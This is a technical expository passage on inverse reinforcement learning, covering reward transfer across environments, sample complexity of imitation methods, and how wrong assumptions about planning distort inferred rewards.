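D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's policy and f is a function to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5, so exp(f) must equal π(a|s). An unrestricted f(s,a) is then log π(a|s), the log-policy reward. To separate the reward from the values, Fu and colleagues require that

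f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. Uchibe's classifier for linearly-solvable problems splits its output in the same way, but compares the expert with a fixed baseline instead of an improving learner.

The split is exact if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are linked in the sense that Cao and colleagues use. In that case the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting it equal to f and rearranging gives

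γ[h(s′) − V(s′)] = [r(s) − V(s)] − [g(s) − h(s)]

The left side depends only on the next state and the right side only on the current one. Any two states that can follow the same state must therefore have the same value of h − V. Chains of such pairs link all the states, so h = V + c for some constant c, and g = r + (1 − γ)c. The constant has no effect on behaviour if the task never ends, but if the agent can end it early, a higher constant makes continuing more attractive.

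When outcomes are random, f only estimates the advantage from a single next state, and the split is approximate. If g may also depend on the action, the split isn't unique, because g = log π(a|s) with h = 0 fits perfectly. Fu and colleagues also claim that, when the true reward depends only on the state, an inferred reward must depend only on the state to transfer to all dynamics. This is too strong, because a potential calculated from the state actually reached also leaves the policy unchanged under all dynamics.

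### An ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested the method on small random decision problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state had a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, even though the dynamics were random. After the researchers changed the dynamics, planning with the recovered reward gave optimal behaviour. A version whose g could also depend on the action learned a shaped advantage instead, and planning with this advantage was only slightly better than acting at random. This is the clearest evidence for the method, because the two versions differ only in the restriction on g.

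The researchers moved a wall in a simulated maze between training and testing to block the old route. The agent reached the goal consistently only with the reward learned by the state-only version of AIRL. The other rewards encouraged it to follow the old route.

The best-known test used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Researchers used expert recordings to teach the ant to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which repeated the test, notes that the healthy ant runs sideways and the disabled ant can't. The disabled ant has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs. The table gives average scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is an adversarial version of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps.

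| What the researchers transferred | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward, state only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

AIRL's ant learned the new gait, while the GAIL and GAN-GCL ants failed to move forward. But AIRL scored only 41% of what the same learning algorithm scored with the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is uneven, since the GAIL policy had no chance to practise with the disabled legs. GAN-GCL did practise, but it performed poorly even on an ordinary ant, where it scored 461 against the expert's 1,538.

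Restricting g can lower performance when the world stays the same. On the Half-Cheetah running robot, the state-only version of AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version without the restriction and 1,811 for the expert. An observer who only wants to imitate the expert therefore has reason to leave g unrestricted, but this gives up the protection against shaping.

Later researchers had mixed results with AIRL. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the disabled-ant test with the original environment code and 16 expert trajectories, but couldn't match AIRL's published performance. *oIRL* (2020) reports tests in which an ant had to crawl sideways with an altered body. AIRL scored 134.3 when one leg was shortened, but −11.6 when all the legs were doubled in length. A reward for moving sideways shouldn't depend on leg length. The low score could mean that the inferred reward still favoured the old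 gait, or that the ant failed to learn a new one. Skalse and colleagues object in general to judging a reward by the policy it produces, because a bad result may be due to either the reward or the learning algorithm.

Success on real data can also be weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Rawat and Rust attribute AIRL's success with taxi routes in Shanghai to the deterministic dynamics of road networks and to the aim, which was to match the observed routes, not to predict behaviour after a change.

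### How different must the training environments be?

Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same decision-maker in a second environment can identify a reward that depends on actions, but their proof assumes that the observer knows the behaviour in both environments exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the observer knows the behaviour only approximately.

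In their example, a decision-maker moves between a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the next state is bad 75% of the time whatever the decision-maker does. In the second, it is bad 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state makes staying there slightly more likely. The two environments meet the formal condition for identification, but behaviour is almost random in both, so the true reward with its sign reversed fits almost perfectly. Suppose that in a third environment the decision-maker can choose whether to leave the good state, and the bad state always leads back to it. With their discount of 0.9, the reversed reward predicts leaving 64% of the time, but the true figure is 34%.

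Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between environments by an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards. If the subspaces for two environments meet at a wide angle, any reward that nearly fits both must be close to the truth. If they are almost parallel, it can be far away, just as a small error in either of two nearly parallel lines moves their crossing point a long way. The smallest angle between the subspaces is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in either environment. The bound uses the second smallest, θ:

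loss in any new environment ≤ ε / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

Here ε is the most by which either expert falls short of optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle quadruples the bound.

They also prove that a reward inferred from a single environment transfers approximately to similar ones, with a bound that depends on the largest angle between the old and new dynamics. The bound covers every reward in the candidate class that fits, so even a log-policy reward transfers approximately if the change is small enough. How small depends on how far ahead the agent plans, because the upper bound they prove on this angle grows with γ/(1 − γ).

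The constants make these bounds hard to use as guarantees. With an entropy bonus, the first bound includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For four actions and γ = 0.9, that term alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. The bound also rises as the experts' behaviour becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst cases and leave open whether the constants can be improved.

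The angle is more useful for choosing between training environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent a step further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the researchers varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations, from a thousand to a million. Stronger wind widened the angle between the two environments. The inferred rewards were also closer to the truth and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the actions swapped. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this geometry to study how an observer should choose environments, with experiments on sets of environments constructed to have particular angles between them.

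### Solving for the old and new environments together

Even with the right normalisation, estimation errors from the old environment can carry over to the new one. The usual procedure infers the reward first and then plans with it as if it were exact. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves for both environments at once. The method needs expert behaviour from the old environment and recorded moves from the new one. The recorded moves can come from anyone and needn't include rewards.

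The method starts from GenPQR's equations, in which the observer estimates a function Q^μ for the old environment and gets the reward by subtracting its average in each state. Write b₁ for the amount by which the estimate fails to satisfy its own Bellman equation, and b₂ for the corresponding discrepancy in the new environment's equation. Near the solution, the joint method in effect sets

b₂ + M(I − γP)⁻¹b₁

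to zero. Here I leaves a function unchanged, P averages over the next state and action in the old environment, and M subtracts the average in each state. An error Δ in Q^μ changes b₂ by MΔ and b₁ by −(I − γP)Δ, so its effects cancel. In the two-step procedure, MΔ goes straight into the new reward. Both procedures still suffer from errors in estimating the dynamics of either environment.

Hao and colleagues compared the two in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 possible treatments. They changed the dynamics, the discount and the noise scale between environments, and assumed that the reward for giving no treatment was known. The table shows mean squared errors, averaged over 100 runs, with 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one.

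| Measure | Two steps | Joint method |
|---|---|---|
| Error in new action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Error in new state values | 83.4 | 6.74 |
| Error in the reward | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| Loss from using the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The joint method reduced the error in state values by a factor of twelve but the loss by only 2%. At two higher noise scales, the loss fell by 4% and 1%. The loss probably fell so little because errors shared by all the actions in a state don't affect the policy. A variant that learned a correction to the two-step solution had a reward error of 18.6, more than three times that of the two-step procedure, yet its policy did as well as the joint method's. The joint method therefore helps a lot with forecasting how well patients will fare but only a little with choosing their treatments. The experiment compared only ways of transferring a reward, so it doesn't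 show how much worse an unchanged copy of the expert's policy would have been.

### Field experiments with people

Nobody knows people's true rewards, so researchers can't calculate most of these scores for human behaviour. But they can forecast how people will respond to a change and then check. Researchers often infer rewards because no similar change has happened before. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past data provide little basis for estimating the effect of lowering it. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions. This forecast is hard to check unless the government changes the taxes.

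Researchers can test the model with a field experiment by fitting it to the control group and then predicting the treatment group's behaviour. Todd and Wolpin did this in 2006 with a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. According to Rawat and Rust, the model accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. Behaviour cloning on the control group could not have predicted this change, because those families had never been offered the payments.

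The result supports the model's assumptions about how families plan and how much money matters to them, but it is much weaker evidence that the researchers had separated rewards from values. If a payment simply adds a known amount to the reward for attending school, every reward that fits the observed behaviour gives the same forecast. Even the log-policy reward would therefore have passed the test, as long as the researchers added the payment on the right scale. A stricter test would change where actions lead, for instance by altering which later schools or jobs a year of schooling makes available.

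Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Their summary in *Selected Abstracts* describes 15 months of reading and payment records from one platform. Two groups, those who pay to continue at once and those who wait for free access, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. The model predicts that free episodes can lead the same reader to buy more later, and that pricing episodes by their content can raise revenue without reducing overall use. Rawat and Rust report that this model, too, accurately predicted a treatment group's behaviour in a field experiment, although the summary mentions only simulated policy changes.

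The study extends AIRL to rewards that depend on the action. As Rawat and Rust explain, the model assumes that leaving the story has a reward of zero and that nothing of value follows. The value of the story at any point, h(s), is therefore minus the log-probability of leaving, as it is for an unfinished text when stopping has a reward of zero. The reward for reading on follows from these values. If 5% of readers leave after an ordinary episode and 1% after a cliffhanger, h(s) is 3.0 after the ordinary episode and 4.6 after the cliffhanger. But if leaving at a cliffhanger is unpleasant in itself, the model's estimate of the value of the episodes to come wrongly includes some of that unpleasantness.

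Wrongly assuming that leaving is worth the same after every episode doesn't affect the forecast for a price change, because a price change alters the reward for reading on by a known amount. The forecast for a change in waiting time does depend on that assumption, because the change alters how soon the next episode arrives and so how heavily readers discount it. An experiment that varied only prices therefore could not confirm the model's predictions about waiting.

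## Which needs less data and a smaller model?

A learner can recover the expert's reward, action values or policy only if its candidate functions include the right one, or something close to it. This assumption is called realizability. It affects data as well as model size, because the number of recordings a learner needs typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Any of the three can be the simplest to represent:

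- **The reward.** In a maze, the reward is one number at the exit, while the policy needs a turn and the values a distance for every junction.
- **The action values.** An employee travels to a meeting on expenses. Fares follow hundreds of rules, but the employer refunds whatever the ticket cost. The rewards include the whole fare table, and the policy includes the employee's habits in choosing between equally good trains. The values are simple: every train that arrives on time is worth the same, and a ticket is worth the price printed on it.
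- **The policy.** A walker follows the signs on a trail whose designer weighed views, mud and gradients on every stretch. The policy is "follow the sign", while the rewards and values need numbers for every stretch.

If the expert is soft-optimal, its values can't be much simpler than its policy, because the softmax rule turns any class of action values into an equally large class of policies. Values have an advantage only when something besides value, such as the employee's habits, determines the expert's choices.

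### Three ways to measure the same shortfall

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, classify imitation methods by what they match between learner and expert, and in whose states. Suppose an expert at the junction always goes via B and walks, for a total reward of −1. A learner takes the direct road half the time, and takes the bus on half its visits to B. Its average total is −1.75, so it falls short by 0.75. There are three ways to calculate this, ignoring entropy:

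- **Compare total rewards.** The difference is −1 + 1.75 = 0.75.
- **Use the learner's action values in the expert's states.** At A, going via B is worth −1.5 to this learner, and its average choice is worth −1.75, a difference of 0.25. At B, walking beats its average choice by 0.5.
- **Use the expert's action values in the learner's states.** At A, the expert's choice is worth −1 and the learner's average choice −1.5, a difference of 0.5. At B the difference is again 0.5, but the learner gets there only half the time, which adds 0.25.

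The true rewards or values are unknown, so the learner looks for a policy that keeps the shortfall small for every candidate function. In the table, T is the number of steps and ε is the average mismatch per step that remains after training, with all candidates scaled to a common range. R is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The losses are worst cases and omit constant factors.

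| What the learner matches | Candidates must include | What the learner needs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The true reward | Practice in the environment | εT |
| Action values, in the expert's states | The values of every policy the learner might try | Recordings only | εT² |
| Action values, in the learner's states | The expert's values | Practice, and an expert to question | εRT |

A walk of 100 steps along a cliff shows where the square comes from. Anyone who falls loses 1 per step for the rest of the walk. Suppose a learner steps off the cliff at the start on 10% of walks. This 10% error occurs at just one of the 100 steps in the expert's walk, so the average mismatch over the expert's states is 0.001, but the learner loses about 10 per walk on average. If the learner matches rewards instead, every step spent at the bottom counts as a mismatch. An average mismatch of 0.001 then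 allows a fall at the start on only one walk in a thousand, and the average loss is 0.1 per walk.

Questioning the expert helps most when mistakes are easy to correct. If the expert can always recover from a mistake in one step, R is 1 and the bound is as good as for matching rewards. If even the expert can't recover, R is about T and the bound is no better than with recordings alone. Matching rewards has the best guarantee, but the learner must search over whole sequences of actions, which can take exponentially longer.

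In tests on a simulated running robot, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward-matching method needed far less expert data than behaviour cloning, although cloning also succeeded with enough data. However, recordings often work better than the bounds suggest. Viano and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that the apparent gap between behaviour cloning and questioning the expert disappears when the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. Viano and colleagues therefore ask what questioning the expert adds when the learner can't represent that policy accurately.

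### When the learner can represent only the values

Viano and colleagues give an example in which the values are far simpler than the policy. A robot's camera image is a string of n bits, and the expert uses some complicated rule on the whole image to choose between action 0 and action 1. Both actions are safe and equally valuable, while action 2 is unsafe. Whatever the rule is, a class of functions with two adjustable numbers contains the expert's action values. Specifying one policy from a class that contains every possible rule takes at least 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits, which is more than a million for n = 20. Although the expert is hard to copy, the task itself is easy, because always choosing action 0 would earn at least as much as the expert does.

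Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), needs only a class that contains the expert's action values. It learns the policy for the first step, then for the second, and so on:

1. It runs the policies it has already learned to reach a sample of states, and asks the expert for an action in each.
2. It alternates SPOIL's two updates of Q and the policy, using these answers in place of recordings.
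3. After many rounds, it averages the policies from all the rounds and moves on to the next step.

Finishing the earlier steps first keeps the sample of states fixed while the policy for the current step changes.

With N candidates, |A| actions and a largest possible total reward of M, OVI comes within ε of the expert's expected return, with probability at least 1 − δ, after about

T⁵ M⁴ log|A| log(N/δ) / ε⁴

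questions, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the expert's policy appears in the formula. The other terms grow quickly, though. Halving ε takes 16 times as many questions, and doubling the number of steps takes 32 times as many, even if M stays the same. If the average of any two candidates is also a candidate, these factors fall to 4 and 8. Viano and colleagues don't know whether value-based methods must depend so heavily on the number of steps.

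OVI matches the expert's return but not necessarily its behaviour. In a synthetic task with a huge number of equally good policies, it reached the expert's return much faster than DAgger, a 2011 method that also questions the expert in the learner's states but then clones the answers. DAgger's trajectories became more like the expert's, while OVI's never did. This may not matter to an engineer, but it matters to an observer who wants to predict the expert's next choice.

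If the expert is optimal, the candidate value functions needn't include its true values. The learner can build one from each candidate policy by giving the maximum value to every action the policy ever chooses and zero to the rest. The resulting class is no larger than the class of policies. But these functions don't record how much better one action is than another, and they fail with an imperfect expert. If an expert chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time, both actions get the same value. The learner would then choose each half the time and, if the actions are worth 1 and 0, get 0.4 less per step than the expert.

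### A known reward and unknown dynamics

In a one-step task, a learner can learn efficiently if its class of candidate rewards contains the true reward. Viano and colleagues prove that this is not enough in two-step tasks, even if the learner knows the reward exactly and can query the expert.

The construction has X rare starting places, each with two buttons. One button leads to a room with a prize and the other to an empty room. The learner is told that the prize is worth 1, but not which button leads to it. The correct button varies independently from place to place, so seeing one place gives no information about the others. Each rare place comes up with probability 4ε/X, and a learner that hasn't seen it can only guess. Getting within ε of the expert therefore takes at least X/(8ε) rounds. With 1,000 rare places and an allowed loss ε of 0.05, that is at least 2,500 rounds.

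Action values would help here because they include the wiring, but a class with the right values for every possible wiring must have 2^X members, and the logarithm of that number again grows with X. An observer with only a reward class has to learn where actions lead from experience or from a model, while a small class of values already contains that information.

The result therefore doesn't apply when the learner knows the dynamics, as with a road map or a language model, where adding a token to a text has a known result. A learner that treated a complete answer as a single action would need only a reward class, but it would have to search among all possible answers. Viano and colleagues suggest using OVI to choose one token at a time. This makes the search tractable, but requires a model that can represent the value of an unfinished answer and an expert that can continue the learner's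 own text. They leave testing this on language models to future work.

### When the expert can't be questioned

The two lower bounds for learners with only recordings also use two-step tasks. The simpler task has three states. Suppose that at a fork, a mountain guide always takes the left path, which leads straight to a hut. The right path leads to two bridges, one of which is broken, and trying the broken one carries a penalty of 1. The guide knows which bridge is sound, so for the guide both paths are worth 0.

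| Action | Value if bridge 1 is sound | Value if bridge 2 is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Left at the fork | 0 | 0 |
| Right at the fork | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bridge 2 | −1 | 0 |

The learner's two candidates are the two columns of values, one of which is exactly correct. Both give the two paths equal values, so a learner that bases its policy on them takes each path half the time. When it takes the right-hand path, it has to guess which bridge is sound, because no recording shows the bridges. Averaged over the two possibilities, it loses 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 however many recordings it has, although asking one question at the bridges would tell it which one is sound.

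Behaviour cloning works here because it copies the left turn and so never reaches the bridges. A value-based learner with a richer function class could also copy the guide by learning a function that ranks the left path higher, but that function would not be the guide's action values. The example also depends on the guide not being soft-optimal. A soft-optimal guide who valued the paths equally would take the right one half the time, and the recordings would soon show which bridge to use.

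The second lower bound applies to every method that uses only recordings, including behaviour cloning. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks with about X states, for which two candidate value functions are again enough. Even so, any method that uses only recordings needs on the order of X/ε of them to come within ε of the expert on every task in the family.

Recordings are enough under stronger conditions. SPOIL, for example, succeeds with a class that contains only the expert's values if the expert is optimal and visits often enough the states that the learner might reach. Viano and colleagues don't consider this condition easy to satisfy in practice.

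### Shrinking the learner's network

Viano and colleagues tested whether values help when the learner's network is too small to copy the expert's policy. The experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on four standard control tasks. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 2 to 64 units in each. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the expert's network had 4,610 parameters and the smallest learner's had 22.

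Behaviour cloning and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories. DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled states from the learner's own trajectories. The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds and scored the average return on a scale where 1 is the expert's return and 0 is that of a very bad policy.

| Task | Return scored as 0 | Expert's return, scored as 1 | Better methods with small networks |
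|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 8 | 500 | Value-based (OVI, SPOIL) |
| Acrobot | −500 | −77.1 | Value-based (OVI, SPOIL) |
| LunarLander | −600 | 270 | Interactive (OVI, DAgger) |
| Pendulum | −1,650 | −176.6 | Interactive (OVI, DAgger) |

With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but their scores fell as the networks shrank. OVI had the highest average score at every size and still did well with two units per layer. SPOIL's scores generally fell faster than OVI's. This fits the theory, because SPOIL's guarantee requires a network that can represent the values of every policy it tries, not just the expert's.

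The experiment supports the method more than it supports the claim that values are simpler than policies. The version of OVI tested also stores its policy in a network, uses one policy for all steps and trains on a mixture of the expert's and the learner's states, none of which is part of the main theorem. The researchers tuned every method at full width and kept those settings for the smaller networks, which may have suited some methods better than others.

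### How fast the error in a reward falls

An observer who wants the reward itself needs a guarantee on how close the estimate comes to the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove such a guarantee for maximum causal entropy inference when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If outcomes are deterministic, the noise scale is 1 and the true reward is among the candidates, the squared error in the weights after n trajectories is about d/n. Here, the error in each direction is weighted in proportion to how much the corresponding feature total varies between trajectories.

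At the junction, the only feature is the number of busy roads crossed, and its variance is 0.244 per journey. The typical error in the weight after n journeys is therefore 1/√(0.244n), or about 0.2 after 100 journeys and 0.02 after 10,000. If nearly all journeys crossed the same number of busy roads and the variance was only 0.01, the observer would need 24 times as many journeys for the same accuracy. The weight would then have little effect on predictions of today's journeys, but it could matter a great deal after the council builds a footbridge.

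The error in the predicted behaviour is about d/(2n), where d is the number of reward features, n is the number of observed trajectories, and error is measured by the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the predicted ones. For a reward with 22 features, like the one for Pittsburgh's taxi drivers, the error is about 11/n, however many road segments the city has. Earlier theory guaranteed only that a comparable error would shrink as 1/√n, so halving it took four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate when outcomes are deterministic.

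Behaviour cloning achieves the same d/n rate if the logarithm of the policy is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. Inverse methods use the dynamics and cloning doesn't, but this gives them no general advantage in how much data they need. To keep the data requirement low, the observer should learn whichever is simpler to describe, the reward or the policy.

Random outcomes can increase the error, because the recorded feature totals then reflect luck as well as choice. Maximizing the likelihood of the choices alone would remove the effect of luck, but that objective can have local maxima below the global maximum. Nobody knows whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate in this case.

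In December 2025, Belomestny and colleagues analysed policies from a general class, without assuming a short list of features. They derive explicit rates for neural networks when the soft action values vary smoothly with the state. Their data are one long run of behaviour instead of separate trajectories, which is closer to how an observer would record an animal or a shopper. The bounds cover only the reward that their least-squares rule selects, which may not be the expert's. When the dynamics are unknown, their bound also includes the error from approximating the dynamics and from stopping the algorithm after finitely many steps.

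These assumptions fit small, well-understood problems better than large ones. Both analyses assume the noise scale is known, and Belomestny and colleagues also assume the discount is known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow the true reward to lie outside the candidate class, but their guarantee is then relative to the best candidate. Their method also needs an accurate model of the dynamics, and they say empirical work is still needed to see how their results apply to practical problems. The richest Google Maps reward had about three parameters for every training trip, so a bound of this kind gives no useful guarantee for it. That reward still predicted routes better than a simple linear one, so counting parameters can greatly overstate how much data a large model needs.

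## What if the decision-maker does not plan as the model assumes?

To infer rewards from behaviour, an observer has to assume how the decision-maker chooses actions based on those rewards. According to Rawat and Rust, economists and machine-learning researchers both assume that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what their actions lead to. But people may look only a short way ahead, act out of habit or have false beliefs.

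Suppose the council closes the footpath at B, so that the bus is the only way home from there. Three travellers with the same tastes have used the junction for years. The first plans the whole journey. The second compares only the rewards of the next step. The third acts on habit, using an action value for each road that the traveller learned from past journeys and that only further journeys can change. The table gives the share of journeys each makes via B.

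| Traveller | Footpath open | Just closed, no notice | Just closed, notice at A | Closed for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 79% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Looks one step ahead | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Acts on learned values | 79% | 79% | 79% | 50% |

Without a notice, the planner has a false belief about B and behaves just like the traveller with the habit.

Now suppose an observer assumes that everyone plans with full knowledge. The observer knows about the closure and every reward except that of the road to B, which is really −1. From the habitual traveller's 79% just after the closure, the observer infers a reward of 0.313. To the observer, the traveller seems to enjoy the road to B, because nothing else would explain heading for a place with only a bus. If the footpath reopens, the observer will predict 93% instead of 79%. From the short-sighted traveller's 73% with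 the footpath open, the observer makes the opposite mistake and infers a reward of −1.313, as if the traveller disliked the road enough to cancel the advantage of having two ways home.

An observer who infers only action values avoids both mistakes. The value of "via B" for the habitual traveller is −0.687 before and just after the closure, and it predicts 79% correctly for as long as the habit lasts. But the observer can't tell how much of that value comes from taste and how much from the memory of a footpath that has closed.

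### Telling planning from habit

A notice at A separates the planner from the habitual traveller because it changes what they know about B before either has been back there. Psychologists use similar logic in the two-step task. A person chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second place but occasionally to the other's. Suppose one option leads to the other's place, and the person wins a prize there. Someone acting on habit will tend to choose the same option again, while someone who plans will switch, because the other option leads to that place more reliably. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, say that people's choices in this task show a planning component, and that adapted versions have provided evidence of planning in rodents.

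A failure to respond to news is weaker evidence of habit, because the short-sighted traveller has no habit but also ignores the notice. The two behave differently only on later journeys, as the habitual traveller gradually learns what B is now worth.

In the 2018 study *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi and colleagues raised nematodes at a constant temperature, with or without food, and recorded their movements on a temperature gradient. Fed worms sought the temperature they had grown up in, while starved worms avoided it. The researchers used the linearly-solvable model to infer values from the movements. They concluded that fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change, while starved worms used only the temperature. This description of the worms' strategies is useful whether they plan or merely have reflexes tuned by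 evolution. A cost calculated from those values is harder to interpret, because it describes what the worm wants only if the worm chooses as the model assumes.

An animal's goal may also change during a recording. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu and colleagues extended Kalweit's inverse Q-learning to split recordings of animals, including mice, into stretches with different intentions and infer a separate reward for each. They report that this predicts behaviour better than earlier methods. A thirsty mouse that drinks and then explores does seem to have changed its goal, but the extra rewards can also compensate for wrong assumptions about how the mouse plans.

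### Looking for information

A decision-maker may also know that its information is poor and act to improve it. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, simulated an agent that had to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The agent sensed its position less accurately the further it was from the light, so it first moved away from the target to the light, then headed for the target once it knew its position.

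A maximum causal entropy method, which assumed that the agent could see its position exactly, recovered the target correctly but wrongly attributed the detour to a preference for the lit side of the room. Straub and colleagues' method correctly attributed the detour to poor vision. Their method keeps a probability distribution over what the agent believes at each moment, updates it as the agent moves, and searches for the costs and noise levels that make the recorded path most likely.

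They also compared the two methods on four control tasks, with 100 random settings of the costs and noise levels for each. The table gives the median error, as a multiple of the true parameter, when the agent's senses were noisy.

| Task | Model of the agent's beliefs | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
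| Pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the data came from simulated agents of the kind it assumes, and because two of the four parameters were noise levels, which the older method was not designed to estimate. An observer of real people would also need to know what form their perceptual noise takes. Still, the light example clearly shows a wrong model producing a false preference, and more recordings of the same detour would only have strengthened the older method's mistaken inference.

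### How far ahead do people look?

As the log-policy reward illustrates, an observer can't infer both the reward and the planning horizon from behaviour in a single unchanged environment. Board games avoid this problem because the players want to win, so the researcher knows the reward and can infer how they plan.

van Opheusden and colleagues used a version of noughts and crosses on a board of four rows by nine columns, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so nobody can plan it to the end from the start. In their model, a player gives each position a quick score by counting features such as three pieces in a row. The player then searches a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line that looks best and dropping unpromising ones. The player also overlooks some features at random. Planning depth is the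 length of the best line in the finished tree.

In the model, the player plans a few moves ahead and relies on stored values for a quick judgement beyond that. Fitted separately to each of 40 people, it predicted 41% of their held-out moves, far more than chance. The squares it searched also correlated with those that players looked at, by 0.54 on average in ten people whose eye movements the researchers tracked.

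Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The quality of the quick scores fell slightly. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth also increased with experience, but the quality of the quick scores improved.

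The increase in depth is better established than the depth itself. The model's estimate is four to six moves, more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the model plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, and choices alone can't show when a person stopped searching. As a check, the researchers gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as expected, though the players did not play better with more time.

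An observer who doesn't know the goal would find these players hard to interpret, because a beginner who overlooks a threat and loses behaves, on that move, like someone who plans perfectly and wants to lose.

Fitting one horizon per person may not be enough either. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in problems that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, the shallowest planner that could solve the problem best matched most of their initial plans. A horizon estimated from easy problems would therefore be too short for hard ones. Planning depth also depends on experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people search shallowly in unfamiliar games, and contrasts this with an expert model, based on the four-in-a-row study, that searches about five moves deep.

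Some methods infer planning faults and preferences together. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, which gives disproportionate weight to the near future. Hula and colleagues estimated planning depth and impulsivity in simple economic games. In such methods, the observer chooses from a list of possible faults and can still mistake an unlisted fault for a preference.

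### Judging stretches of behaviour

Researchers can also show people two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Many language-model developers train on such comparisons. In the usual model, people add up the rewards in each stretch and prefer the larger total, with softmax noise. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people instead compare regret, meaning how much worse the choices in each stretch were than the best ones available. When outcomes are deterministic, a stretch's regret is minus the sum of the advantages of its actions.

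At the junction, one stretch might show a traveller walking home from B, with a reward of 0, and another a traveller going from A to B, with a reward of −1. A judge who adds up rewards prefers the walk home 73% of the time, while one who compares regret is indifferent because both travellers made the best choice they had. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than total reward did.

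If judges compare regret and the learner assumes that they add up rewards, the learner will mistake advantages for rewards. In a 2023 follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues call the result a highly shaped reward, so it may mislead in an environment where actions have different effects. Errors in the estimates can also cause trouble in the original environment. The best action always has a true advantage of zero, so an agent that acts well gains nothing by carrying on or by finishing. It may go round in circles to collect more reward if the estimates are slightly too high, or end the task early if they are too low. Knox and colleagues found that the mistake does little harm once the learner avoids one specific pitfall, but that it is simpler to choose the action with the highest advantage and not plan.

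The regret model also includes an assumption about planning, because a judge must know the best available choices to compare others with them. A judge who hasn't heard that the footpath is closed will approve of going via B.

### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't determine either the reward or the planning when both are unknown. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, and for any reward, some planner produces that policy. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

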